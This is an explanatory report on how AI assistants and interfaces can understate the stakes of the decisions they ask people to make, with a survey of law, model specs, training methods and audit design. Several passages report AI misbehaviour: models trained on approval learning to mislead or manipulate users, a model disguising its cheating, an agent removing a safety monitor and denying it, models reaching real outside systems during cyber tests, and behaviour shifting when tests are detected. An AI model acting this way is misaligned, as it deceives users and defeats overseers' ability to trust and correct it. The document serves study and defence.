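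Only the aggressive design made people angry, so a company that wants to keep its customers may do best with mild pressure, which is also harder for regulators to spot. Participants with less education were more susceptible to the mild design, so its costs may fall more heavily on people who can least afford them.

A second experiment with more than 3,000 people tested techniques separately. Hiding the price in less prominent text and asking a confusingly worded question were among the most effective, and obstacles to declining also worked well. Urging people to act quickly had no clear effect. This fits the idea that deceptive design works largely by keeping people from understanding the choice, and less by making them want the product. The plan was dubious and supposedly chosen for participants by an unfamiliar company, so the percentages might be quite different for a useful service from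 a familiar brand.

### Why silence works

In theory, hiding bad news shouldn't help a seller. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The seller knows the number and can prove it at no cost, but may also say nothing. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect an average quality of 3. The argument then goes in steps:

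1. Sellers with a 4 or 5 reveal it, because buyers would otherwise underrate them.
2. Buyers realize that a silent seller must have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so sellers with a 3 reveal it too.
3. Silence now means a 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 speak up.
4. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by speaking, and buyers know what their silence means.

The argument that everyone ends up informed without a disclosure law depends on buyers assuming the worst when a seller discloses nothing, and people often don't. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, describes an experiment in which one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to another, who then had to guess it. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the player with the number earned more when the guess was high.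 Players revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Guessers who received no number tended to guess too high, so hiding a low number raised the hider's earnings. The players who hid numbers had judged quite accurately how trusting the guessers would be.

Guessers were too trusting unless they received repeated feedback about what the silent players had hidden. Software users rarely get such feedback. A Prime subscriber may not notice one more Amazon charge on a card statement, and someone who approved the deletion of old files may not look for the tax records until the following year.

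The theory also depends on buyers knowing that there is something to reveal, as the guessers in the experiment knew there was a number. A shopper who clicks "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" without realizing that a subscription is on offer doesn't wonder what it costs, so even a very suspicious person could miss it. For the same reason, telling users to be more skeptical of AI assistants would be a weak remedy for assistants that understate the stakes.

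Constant suspicion would waste users' time. If an assistant mentioned no risks before running a harmless test, a user who treated that silence as a warning would investigate for nothing. People can rely on silence only if the asker reliably speaks up when something important is at stake.

Requiring disclosure helps, but askers can comply without being clear. In *Complex Disclosure*, another experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, players had to report their number truthfully but could make it hard to read, for example by writing it as a long sum. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and this benefited them because readers made systematic mistakes. The dense script in a coding agent's approval prompt can have the same effect without anyone intending it. This is a reason for rules like those in the Amazon order, which cover where the price appears as well as whether it appears.

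### What the law covers when an AI asks

An AI assistant can mislead people without any buttons. It could ask "Want free delivery on this?" and treat a yes as permission to start a subscription. The American law that Amazon broke applies to anyone who sells online this way, so a company couldn't avoid it by replacing the orange button with a chatbot. Violations are harder to find in conversation because a model can word the question differently for every customer. This is one reason researchers have begun to test chatbots for deceptive behavior.

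The European Union has broader rules, though they were written with different problems in mind.

| Rule | Key wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms may not deceive or manipulate users through their interfaces, or otherwise impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions" | Has applied to platforms generally since February 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" | Has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
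| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 13 to 15 | People must receive information about "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of certain automated decisions about them | Has applied since May 2018 |
| Digital Fairness Act | No agreed text. The European Commission's plans include deceptive design and subscription traps | Not law. The Commission held a consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for late 2026 |

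Suppose an accountant's AI assistant asks "Tidy up old files?" at work and she agrees, which destroys a client's records. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act probably doesn't apply, because an online platform is legally a service that spreads its users' content to the public, and this exchange was private. Article 25 also excludes practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law already covers. EU consumer law forbids traders to omit material information that a consumer needs for a purchasing decision, but the accountant was acting for her firm and wasn't buying anything.

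The AI Act is a closer fit. It covers harm to other people, such as the client, and techniques whose aim or effect is to distort a decision. A company therefore can't escape the Act just by denying that it meant to manipulate anyone. But losing one set of records might not amount to "significant harm", and a vague question from an assistant that never opened the folder might not be a "purposefully" deceptive technique. If so, the Act would not cover the many cases in which the asker has misjudged the stakes rather than hidden them.

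The GDPR's phrase "envisaged consequences" comes closest to a duty to disclose stakes. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. But this duty mainly concerns decisions that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, whereas the accountant made the decision herself at the software's request.

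None of these rules imposes a general duty on an AI to tell people what depends on their answer before they give it. The gap is widest where nobody is selling anything, as when an AI asks for a rating, a label for an image or an opinion on a moral dilemma. Other laws may still help, but only after the loss. The client could sue the accountant's firm, for example, and the firm might have a claim against the software company. A law requiring a warning with every question would be a poor solution, since people would soon click through the warnings as they do with cookie notices. A narrower duty could cover actions that are hard to undo or that affect people who aren't part of the conversation.

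The Digital Fairness Act could close part of the gap, depending on its final text, but as a consumer law it would probably not protect the accountant.

### Anthropic's request to train on chats

AI companies also design consent screens. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would start training its Claude models on the chats and coding sessions of consumers who allowed it. It would keep their data for up to five years, compared with 30 days for consumers who did not agree. Existing users had until September 28 to decide, a deadline Anthropic later extended to October 8. The change did not affect business customers.

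Existing users saw a pop-up about updated terms with a large "Accept" button. The switch for the training permission was below it in smaller print, already set to "On". TechCrunch's *Anthropic users face a new choice* (2025) criticized this layout over the concern that people might click "Accept" without noticing that they were agreeing to share their chats.

Anthropic presented the change as a choice for users. It said the data would help improve Claude's coding and reasoning and make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate, so they would flag fewer innocent conversations. It also said it would filter or obscure sensitive data, not sell users' data to third parties, and let users change the setting at any time.

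The pop-up was more open than Amazon's shipping button. It mentioned training on the same screen as the choice, and refusing took one extra click and carried no penalty. Yet it used two of the same techniques, an unequal layout and a preselected option. Someone who clicked the most prominent button to get back to work would have given permission even without thinking about it, so the acceptance rate would be weak evidence of how many users wanted to take part.

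In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a box ticked in advance does not count as consent to cookies that track people online. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's preset switch, because a user who leaves it alone may simply not have seen it. The ruling doesn't make Anthropic's screen unlawful, since a company can sometimes process personal data on grounds other than consent.

The choice was also only partly reversible, because turning the setting off later kept new chats out of training but could not remove old ones from models Anthropic had already trained. That may have mattered more than the five-year storage period to someone who had discussed an illness or a friend's divorce with Claude. Anthropic could have offered two buttons of equal size, "Allow training" and "Don't allow", with a line above them: "We keep chats you share for up to five years, and can't remove them from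 models we have already trained." Fewer people would probably have agreed, which would have left Anthropic with less data to improve its safety systems but better grounds for believing that those who agreed had meant to.

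## Written rules for AI models and ways to train stake disclosure

No general law requires an AI to tell people what depends on their answers, so disclosure is mostly determined by how the developer trained the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. OpenAI's Model Spec contains more specific instructions. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend, and the others are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency and acting with care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models now take more consequential actions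 and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports a similar admission from OpenAI.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies object to misleading people with true words. Under the constitution, Claude should basically never deceive anyone, including by creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. An assistant that knew about the tax records would break this rule by asking "Tidy up old files?" The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published a year before the reorganization treated deliberately withholding context that would materially change a user's understanding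 as a form of lying. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version requires the model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

The companies also want their models to volunteer information. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out others it notices, because the user probably wants the whole program to work. OpenAI gives the example of an angry email that the user might regret sending. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked, but it may not treat what it predicts the user will eventually decide as a decision already made (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

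Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and thinks pausing to confirm is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. OpenAI's models should state their assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

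Neither document appears to cover what a model should tell people when it asks them to decide. The general honesty rules apply to questions as well as answers, and both companies give guidance on when to ask. But a model could follow that guidance, stop before deleting the folder, and still ask a question that nobody could answer sensibly. The 2025 Model Spec has a related example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. There the assistant misreads the user's vague request, whereas the problem here is that the user misreads the assistant's question, such as "Tidy up old files?"

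A short addition would close this gap: "When you ask someone to decide, state the most important consequence you know of, whether they can undo it, and who else it affects. If you haven't checked, say so. Don't warn of consequences you have no reason to expect."

Companies that build products on these models can also limit what users hear. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. Claude should comply, because the airline plausibly wants to avoid seeming to predict delays. Claude should also tell customers that it can't discuss the subject. A shop that told Claude not to mention that a free trial renews would have a much weaker case, because under the constitution businesses get less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be.

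OpenAI has made one relevant rule easier to override. The requirement that its models "control and communicate side effects" used to be a root-level rule, which nobody outside OpenAI could change. It is now a user-level rule, which users can explicitly turn off, as can developers under the hierarchy in the 2025 version. It is reasonable to let users do this, much as a patient may decline to hear about risks, but letting a developer do it is riskier when the developer profits if the user agrees. The honesty rules would still forbid outright deception. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an analysis by Claude Opus that it makes little difference in practice.

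### A draft rule for advice on big decisions

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), by the research group Forethought, comes closer to stake disclosure. Forethought published it in April after a couple of days' work and calls its conclusions very tentative. Under the draft, an AI adviser should tell people when a decision is unusually consequential and ask whether they should make it quickly, alone or with the information they have. The adviser can raise harms to others, but should do so openly, with a phrase like "One thing that I'll flag separately".

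The author tried four scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one, an executive at an AI company is about to meet four teams who will lobby for computing power. The author wanted the AI to point out that AI now does most of the company's thinking, so dividing up the computing power is like deciding how many people each team may hire. The AIs instead went straight into the details of the teams' plans. Four scenarios written and judged by one person can't show how common this failure is, but it's plausible because models usually just answer the question they're given.

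The draft tells the AI to challenge a user's framing of a decision when it is too narrow, but doesn't cover how the AI should frame decisions it asks users to make. One of its safeguards would also work badly in approval prompts. It tells the AI to drop a reframing that it expects will frustrate the user, which makes sense when someone asks about a career change. But a developer who has clicked through 50 prompts will find any extra sentence frustrating, even a warning that the action will delete a database. The draft's other test, whether the user would thank the AI now or in hindsight, suits approval prompts better.

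### Why training can favor the vague question

Written rules compete with everything else a developer rewards. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant when the user says yes. The assistant has two ways of asking about the folder, and starts by using each half the time:

- "Tidy up old files?", which gets a yes from 80% of users
- "Delete 212 files for good? They include what looks like the only copy of your tax records", which gets a yes from 50%

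A simple way to train on approval is to keep the questions that got a yes and teach the model to imitate them. Out of 1,000 questions, the vague wording earns 400 yeses and the clear one 250. The vague wording therefore makes up 400 ÷ 650, or 62%, of the examples the model learns from. If the model then asks in those proportions and the developer repeats the process, the odds keep multiplying:

odds of the vague wording after n rounds = (0.8 ÷ 0.5)ⁿ = 1.6ⁿ

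After five rounds the assistant uses the vague wording 91% of the time, and after ten rounds 99%. The numbers are invented and real training is more complicated, but it also favors vaguer questions whenever they win more approval. This can happen without the developer asking for vagueness or the model being trained to deceive. Rewarding completed tasks can have the same effect, because the task of clearing the folder stays unfinished when the user says no.

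Models can learn to win approval at people's expense. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human-style approval and then had people check the answers under time pressure. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

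Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A model could learn, for example, to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking system had failed. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, models learned to identify them and behave properly with everyone else. Filtering out bad responses helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The simulated users were language models, so the experiment couldn't show how often this would happen with people. Five months later, OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update provided some evidence from real use, although thumbs ratings were only one suspected cause of the sycophancy.

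Later models still sometimes misdescribe their work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with tempting shortcuts. The model's cheating rate looked close to zero on most of them. In some of the runs that the automated grader marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so plausible that peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong. But the numbers in those explanations differed from the ones in the model's code by enough to change what the solution did. Although the research was quick and tentative, it shows how a plausible explanation can convince even someone who is looking for cheating.

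None of these studies measured how models word their requests for approval, so the claim that approval training produces questions that understate the stakes is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

### Teaching by principle and example

The most direct remedy is to write down what a good question contains and train the model on examples. Anthropic already uses its constitution this way for Claude's general behavior. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the uses include generating synthetic training data and ranking responses. OpenAI says it is testing new methods for teaching models the values in its Spec. Neither company has published results on stake disclosure.

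This method can teach a model to give warnings without teaching it what they are for. A model trained on a hundred demonstrations containing "This cannot be undone" may add the sentence to a command that lists the files in a folder. Askell and colleagues worry about a more general version of this problem. If they taught Claude always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when that didn't serve the person, Claude might generalize this into caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. A rule requiring a warning on every request could have the same effect.

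The choice of examples therefore matters. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases. The invoice with changed bank details may be one of these, since almost anyone would check it. A harder case is an invoice that is 15% higher than last month's, from a supplier that often raises its prices. For stake disclosure, developers could pair similar requests that need different wording, such as two requests to delete 212 files where only one set of files has a backup. A model that had only learned to treat every deletion as risky would get one request in each pair wrong.

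### Scoring predictions against what happens

Another approach is to have the model predict the consequences of an action, then score the prediction once they are known. Suppose the assistant states the probability that the user will need the deleted tax records. A common scoring method, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the user needed the records and 0 if not. Lower is better, and on average the model does best by stating the true probability. The average penalty for missing it is

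(stated probability − true probability)²

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) added a Brier score to the training of language models on questions with known answers. The models' stated confidence became more accurate, and they answered just as many questions correctly. Predicting what will happen to a user's files is harder. Using such scores to improve approval prompts is still a proposal.

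The formula also handles rare disasters poorly. If the tax office asks one household in fifty for its records, the true probability is 2%. An assistant that claims 0% receives an average penalty of only 0.0004, the same as one that claims 4%. But a user who hears "no risk" may delete the only copy, while one who hears 4% will probably act as they would have at 2%. A logarithmic score handles this better because it gives an infinite penalty to a model that calls an event impossible if the event then happens.

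Missing data is harder to fix. If the user says no, nobody learns what the deletion would have done, and if the user says yes, the consequences may take a year to appear. A developer could fill in some of the missing data by running the action on a copy of the computer. The test would show which files disappear and whether other programs stop working, but not that the user's wife needed one of the deleted receipts. A model could also predict the consequences accurately and leave them out of its question, so the developer would have to score the question as well as the prediction.

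Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *RLHS*. Raters judged a shopping assistant's advice after seeing a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the product had the feature the customer wanted. Assistants trained on these ratings helped people reach their goals better than assistants trained on immediate ratings. This is the nearest published test of the idea, though it covered product advice, not requests for permission.

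### Grading against an informed decision

A developer could also reward a question according to whether people answer it as they would if they knew everything relevant. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 50 would approve the deletion if fully informed and 50 would refuse. The invented figures below compare the two earlier wordings with an alarmist one, "WARNING: deleting these files could bring a tax investigation."

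| Wording | Approvals from the 50 who would approve if informed | Approvals from the 50 who would refuse if informed | Total approval | Answers that match the informed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 48 | 32 | 80% | 66% |
| Clear | 46 | 4 | 50% | 92% |
| Alarmist | 18 | 2 | 20% | 66% |

Approval training would reward the vague wording, while training on matching decisions would reward the clear wording and penalize the vague and alarmist ones equally.

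To collect such data, researchers could show people the model's question, record their answers, then give them a full description of the action and ask whether they would change their answers. Using a second model in place of people would be much cheaper, but it may not know that a blurred photograph of a dog matters to someone. Real people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. If the files aren't theirs, they also have little to lose, so they may answer differently than they would if the stakes were real (hypothetical bias). Whoever writes the full description can also slant it.

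If the developer uses a model to predict what informed people would choose, the trained model might also learn to skip the question and act on its own prediction. OpenAI's rule against treating such a prediction as the user's decision would forbid this. The method is safer if it is used only to grade questions during training and a person still answers them in real use. No one seems to have published an attempt to train approval prompts this way.

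### Separate honest reports

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately from everything else a model is rewarded for. After the model finishes an answer, it gets another message requesting a confession, which is a report of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated on a test loses no reward by admitting it.

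The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking and found that when it misbehaved, it often admitted this in its confession. Training modestly improved the honesty of the confessions. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so if a model misbehaved in 10% of them, it would have failed to confess nearly half the time it misbehaved.

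A confession also comes too late to help someone decide whether to delete a folder. A developer could instead ask the model for the report just before the approval prompt appears, with an instruction such as "List the consequences of this action, what you haven't checked, and anything important that your question leaves out." Another program could then add any missing fact to the question. The reward for the report would have to stay separate from the reward for finishing the task, or the model would again gain by leaving out the tax records. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

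The method works only if the grader can tell an honest report from a dishonest one. Constantin mentions a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which an agent removed a safety monitor and later denied it. A grader with a log of the agent's actions could catch such a denial, which is a reason to compare reports with an independent record, as the Cumulative Consent Ledger does. Logs are less useful for consequences that haven't happened yet.

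### Learning when to ask

Developers have made the most progress in training models to recognize when to ask for confirmation. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser to shop and fill in forms. OpenAI had trained it to ask before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, averaged over about 600 test tasks.

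That figure doesn't include needless questions. Suppose 20 of an agent's next 1,000 actions call for confirmation. At Operator's rate, the agent will ask about 18 of them. If it also asks about 10% of the other 980, the user gets 98 needless questions, which is 84% of all the prompts they see. Operator's real rate of needless questions may be far lower, but the developer has to measure it, because needless questions add to approval fatigue. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants agents to fill in the details of a task themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects, which would keep the number of prompts down.

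An agent can also ask for confirmation at the right moment without telling the user what is at stake. Operator's 92% confirmation rate would be the same whether it asked "Continue?" or told the user that the ticket was non-refundable. To train stake disclosure, a developer would have to grade the content of these questions as well as their timing, and published confirmation rates cover only the timing.

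### When the model has the stakes wrong

All these methods assume that the model knows, or could find out, what its action will do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was badly wrong about this. During cybersecurity tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorized access to the real systems of outside organizations.

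Like Ender, the models thought a real operation was an exercise because the people in charge had told them so, though here those people believed it too. But the models also had evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic concluded that they discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, and found no sign that they had tried to conceal anything. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

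If one of these models had paused to ask a tester, "Run this against the practice server?", the question would have matched what the tester believed but understated the stakes, because it left out the signs that the server belonged to a stranger. A better question would have been, "You told me this network is offline, but I seem to be getting replies from a real company. Should I stop?" The model could ask this without knowing whether the network was really offline, because it would only be reporting the evidence against what it was told.

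Motivated reasoning makes honest disclosure of the stakes harder to train. Believing that nothing is real allows a model to finish its task, so rewarding finished tasks could strengthen that belief, for the same reason that it strengthens vague requests such as "Tidy up old files?" A model trained to disclose honestly what it believes would then pass its mistake on to the user.

But mistaking reality for a simulation can't be the whole explanation for such behavior. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organizations. The four earlier incidents seem to have been much rarer. Anthropic first searched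 about 141,000 transcripts, then 481 million, and found no others as severe. However, most of the 481 million came from other kinds of work, so the four incidents can't be used to calculate a rate for cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's constitution calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" even when Claude suspects a test (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). OpenAI's new root-level rule requires models to treat side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if someone describes the task as a simulation. Mowshowitz finds it odd that this rule covers only side effects, since direct effects can do as much damage. The exception for explicit instructions is a bigger weakness, because it applies even when a tester sincerely but wrongly tells the model that nothing it does has real effects.

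Developers can also train models to find out more before they ask for a decision. The file assistant, for example, could have opened the folder. If a developer penalizes only the concealment of known facts, a model can avoid the penalty by never looking and then saying "I have not checked what these files contain." The reward should therefore depend on what a quick and permitted check would have shown. Where no such check exists, admitting ignorance should earn the full reward.

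### Making false alarms costly

A developer who penalizes only missing warnings will get a model that warns about everything. Take 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. If a missed danger costs 20 points and a needless warning costs nothing, the model gets a perfect score by attaching a warning to all 1,000. If a needless warning costs one point, the same policy costs 970 points, and the model does better by warning only when

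chance of danger × 20 > chance of no danger × 1

which means when the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The developer sets this threshold by choosing the two penalties. The penalty for a missed danger should be much higher when the loss is permanent or falls on other people, and lower when the files will sit in a recycle bin for thirty days.

Training should penalize exaggerated warnings separately. A grader that checks only whether a warning is present will score "These files may include tax records" and "You could face a tax investigation" equally, even if the second is exaggerated. If a model can abandon a difficult task without losing points when the user refuses, training can favor wording that frightens people into refusing. Training can also favor exaggeration if the developer penalizes a model for harm only when users weren't warned about it.

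Anthropic's constitution supports treating both errors as failures. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, and that the risks of too much caution are just as real to Anthropic as the risks of harm or dishonesty. In stake disclosure, too much caution does harm when a false warning leads people to refuse safe updates and later ignore true warnings.

### Disclosing only under test

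A model may also learn to state the stakes in training but go back to asking vague questions in ordinary use. If the training scenarios are easy to recognize, for example because a folder named "old_files" always contains something valuable, the model may learn to state the stakes only in similar scenarios.

Some evidence suggests that recent models adjust their behavior in this way. When peralice added a line to one task saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, Fable 5.2's use of a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a single task, which peralice picked because it was the most likely to show a change. In Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points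 out, Anthropic hasn't shown how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

The change isn't always for the better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions when they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six made good decisions less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and naming the wrong purpose made them worse. This may explain why peralice's added line had such an effect, since it mentioned behavior as well as testing.

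A model trained to disclose stakes could make the same kind of mistake. If it thinks a request to delete files is a test of efficiency, it may ask the shortest question that gets a yes. Developers can make this less likely by mixing the training scenarios into ordinary work, such as a long coding task in which one command out of sixty overwrites a colleague's changes. They can also run each scenario with and without a hint about its purpose, and reward the model only if the user learns the same facts both times.

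## How stake disclosure could be audited

A developer that tests its own model chooses the scenarios and benefits from a good result. An outside auditor could compare what people think depends on their answer to the model with what actually depends on it. Nobody seems to have published a full audit of this kind for an AI's requests for decisions, although researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

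### The procedure

Suppose an auditor wants to examine the home assistant that asked to tidy up the tax records. The audit has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of requests that real users received, exactly as they appeared on the screen.
2. Work out from records what each answer would have led to.
3. Show the requests to readers who resemble the users, and ask what they think depends on the answer.
4. Compare the readers' beliefs with the records.
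5. Randomly assign other people to the original wording or a fully informed one, and measure the disclosure effect.

A random sample would consist mostly of trivial requests. If one request in a hundred is for something irreversible, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. The auditor should therefore draw extra requests for approval to delete, send or pay for something, then weight the results to get the overall rates right. Even if none of 300 random requests is misleading, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 misleading requests a day for an assistant that makes a million a day.

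The records should include backups, file listings and the commands the assistant ran. The assistant's own account isn't enough, because it may have misjudged the stakes. If the user refused, the auditor can run the action on a copy of the computer to see what it would have done. Risks count even if they never materialized, so deleting the tax records was serious whether or not the tax office ever asked for them.

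The auditor should first ask readers an open question, such as "What will happen if you click yes?", because a question like "Could you lose any tax records?" would give away the answer. Afterwards the auditor can ask whether the action is reversible and who else it affects. On a comprehension test in Hossain and colleagues' ledger study, volunteers got 57.1% right with the conventional prompt and 81.7% with the ledger. The auditor should also test readers under realistic conditions, since someone paid to study a single prompt will notice more than a user who has already answered fifty.

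The comparison can reveal errors in both directions, as in these invented results:

| Request | What the records show | What most readers expect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tidy up old files?" | Permanent deletion of 212 files, some of them irreplaceable | Files sorted into folders | Understated |
| "Move 40 photos to the recycle bin?" | 40 photos recoverable for thirty days | The same | Accurate |
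| "WARNING: this update could destroy your data" | A routine update, with a backup made first | A serious risk of losing files | Overstated |

The audit also needs the randomized step because readers may be wrong about something that wouldn't change their decision. The auditor should test the informed wording on some readers before using it, to check that it doesn't exaggerate the stakes.

### How many people to ask

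Suppose 55% of people approve the original requests and 45% would approve the informed ones. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting that fall (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the wording makes no difference. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is approximately

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

where p and q are the two approval rates and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and false-alarm rate. In this case it comes to

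7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 390

Smaller effects are much more expensive to detect. A fall of five points, from 52.5% to 47.5%, would take about 1,570 decisions per group.

The ledger study was too small to settle whether the ledger beats a chronological log. By the same formula, detecting a difference between approval rates of 32.5% and 24.2% takes about 460 decisions per interface. Hossain and colleagues had 120, which gave them only about a 30% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

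Even 460 is too few if people answer more than once. Each volunteer judged six unsafe requests, so the 120 decisions weren't independent. The standard correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (decisions per person − 1) × correlation between one person's decisions

If the correlation is 0.2, which is a guess, the multiplier is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. The study would then need 920 decisions per interface, from about 153 people instead of the 20 it had.

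The auditor must also decide how many requests to test. If 780 people answer "Tidy up old files?", the auditor learns little about the assistant's other requests. By spreading the same people over 40 requests, the auditor would learn more about the assistant overall, but with about ten people per version, couldn't tell which requests are poorly worded. Running a full-sized test on each of the 40 would produce about two false alarms even if every request were perfectly worded. The auditor should therefore announce the main comparison in advance. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister theirs and call their analyses exploratory.

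### Real, simulated and remembered stakes

Most experiments simulate the stakes, as Anthropic did with its planted command, because an auditor can't let someone destroy their own tax records to test whether a warning would have helped. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency wallets, randomly assigned people to one of two approval screens in an offline simulator with no money at risk. With nothing to lose, people may click carelessly on both screens, which could make the measured effect of disclosure too small, or take the extra facts as a hint, which could make it too large.

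The auditor could avoid this by convincing people that the stakes are real, as Bostyn and colleagues did in their mouse experiment, but the auditor would then be overstating the stakes in order to test whether an AI discloses them honestly. Secretly keeping a backup creates the same problem, because "Delete 212 files for good?" would then be false.

Small real stakes are more honest than invented ones. Participants could spend twenty minutes arranging a photo album and earn a $5 bonus if the album survives the session. The auditor would tell them at the start that they might lose both because of the assistant's requests. But people won't be as careful about losing $5 as they would be about losing their tax records, so disclosure may still affect them differently than it would in real use.

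A developer could also run the trial on its own product by giving a random half of users the fuller wording. The other half would keep the current wording, so they would be no less informed than they are now, and everyone would be making a real decision. This is probably the best design when users can undo the action. It is hard to defend for irreversible actions once the auditor has good reason to think the current wording misleads people.

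An auditor can study past decisions, which had real stakes, without putting anyone at new risk. If a developer changed a prompt in March, the auditor can compare approvals before and after, though the model or its users may have changed at the same time. The auditor needs the developer's own logs for this, because public reports of accidents are less useful. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analyzed 695 incidents and found that incident databases often leave out what happened between the agent and the person.

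Finally, the auditor can interview users, including those who said no, about what they knew when they decided. A week after the deletion, an interviewer could also show users what it removed and ask whether they would still have said yes, but this is a weaker test because regret depends partly on luck. Someone may feel fine about a decision they didn't understand because they never needed the files, or regret a sensible risk because it went badly.

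Satisfaction is an even weaker guide. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary financial or emotional problems with an AI. Some of the AIs were secretly instructed to push people toward a harmful option. For emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with a manipulative AI and 12.8% with a neutral one. Yet between 76% and 87% of people in the manipulated groups called the AI helpful.

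Sabour and colleagues screened out vulnerable people, used only hypothetical decisions and explained everything afterwards. An audit with simulated stakes should take similar precautions.

### What existing tests measure

No published test seems to measure directly whether an AI's requests understate the stakes. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of deceptive design in chatbots, used 660 prompts to draw out six kinds of behavior, including flattery, favoring the developer's own products and changing the meaning of a text while summarizing it. Across 14 models, these behaviors appeared in 48% of conversations, and the rate for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

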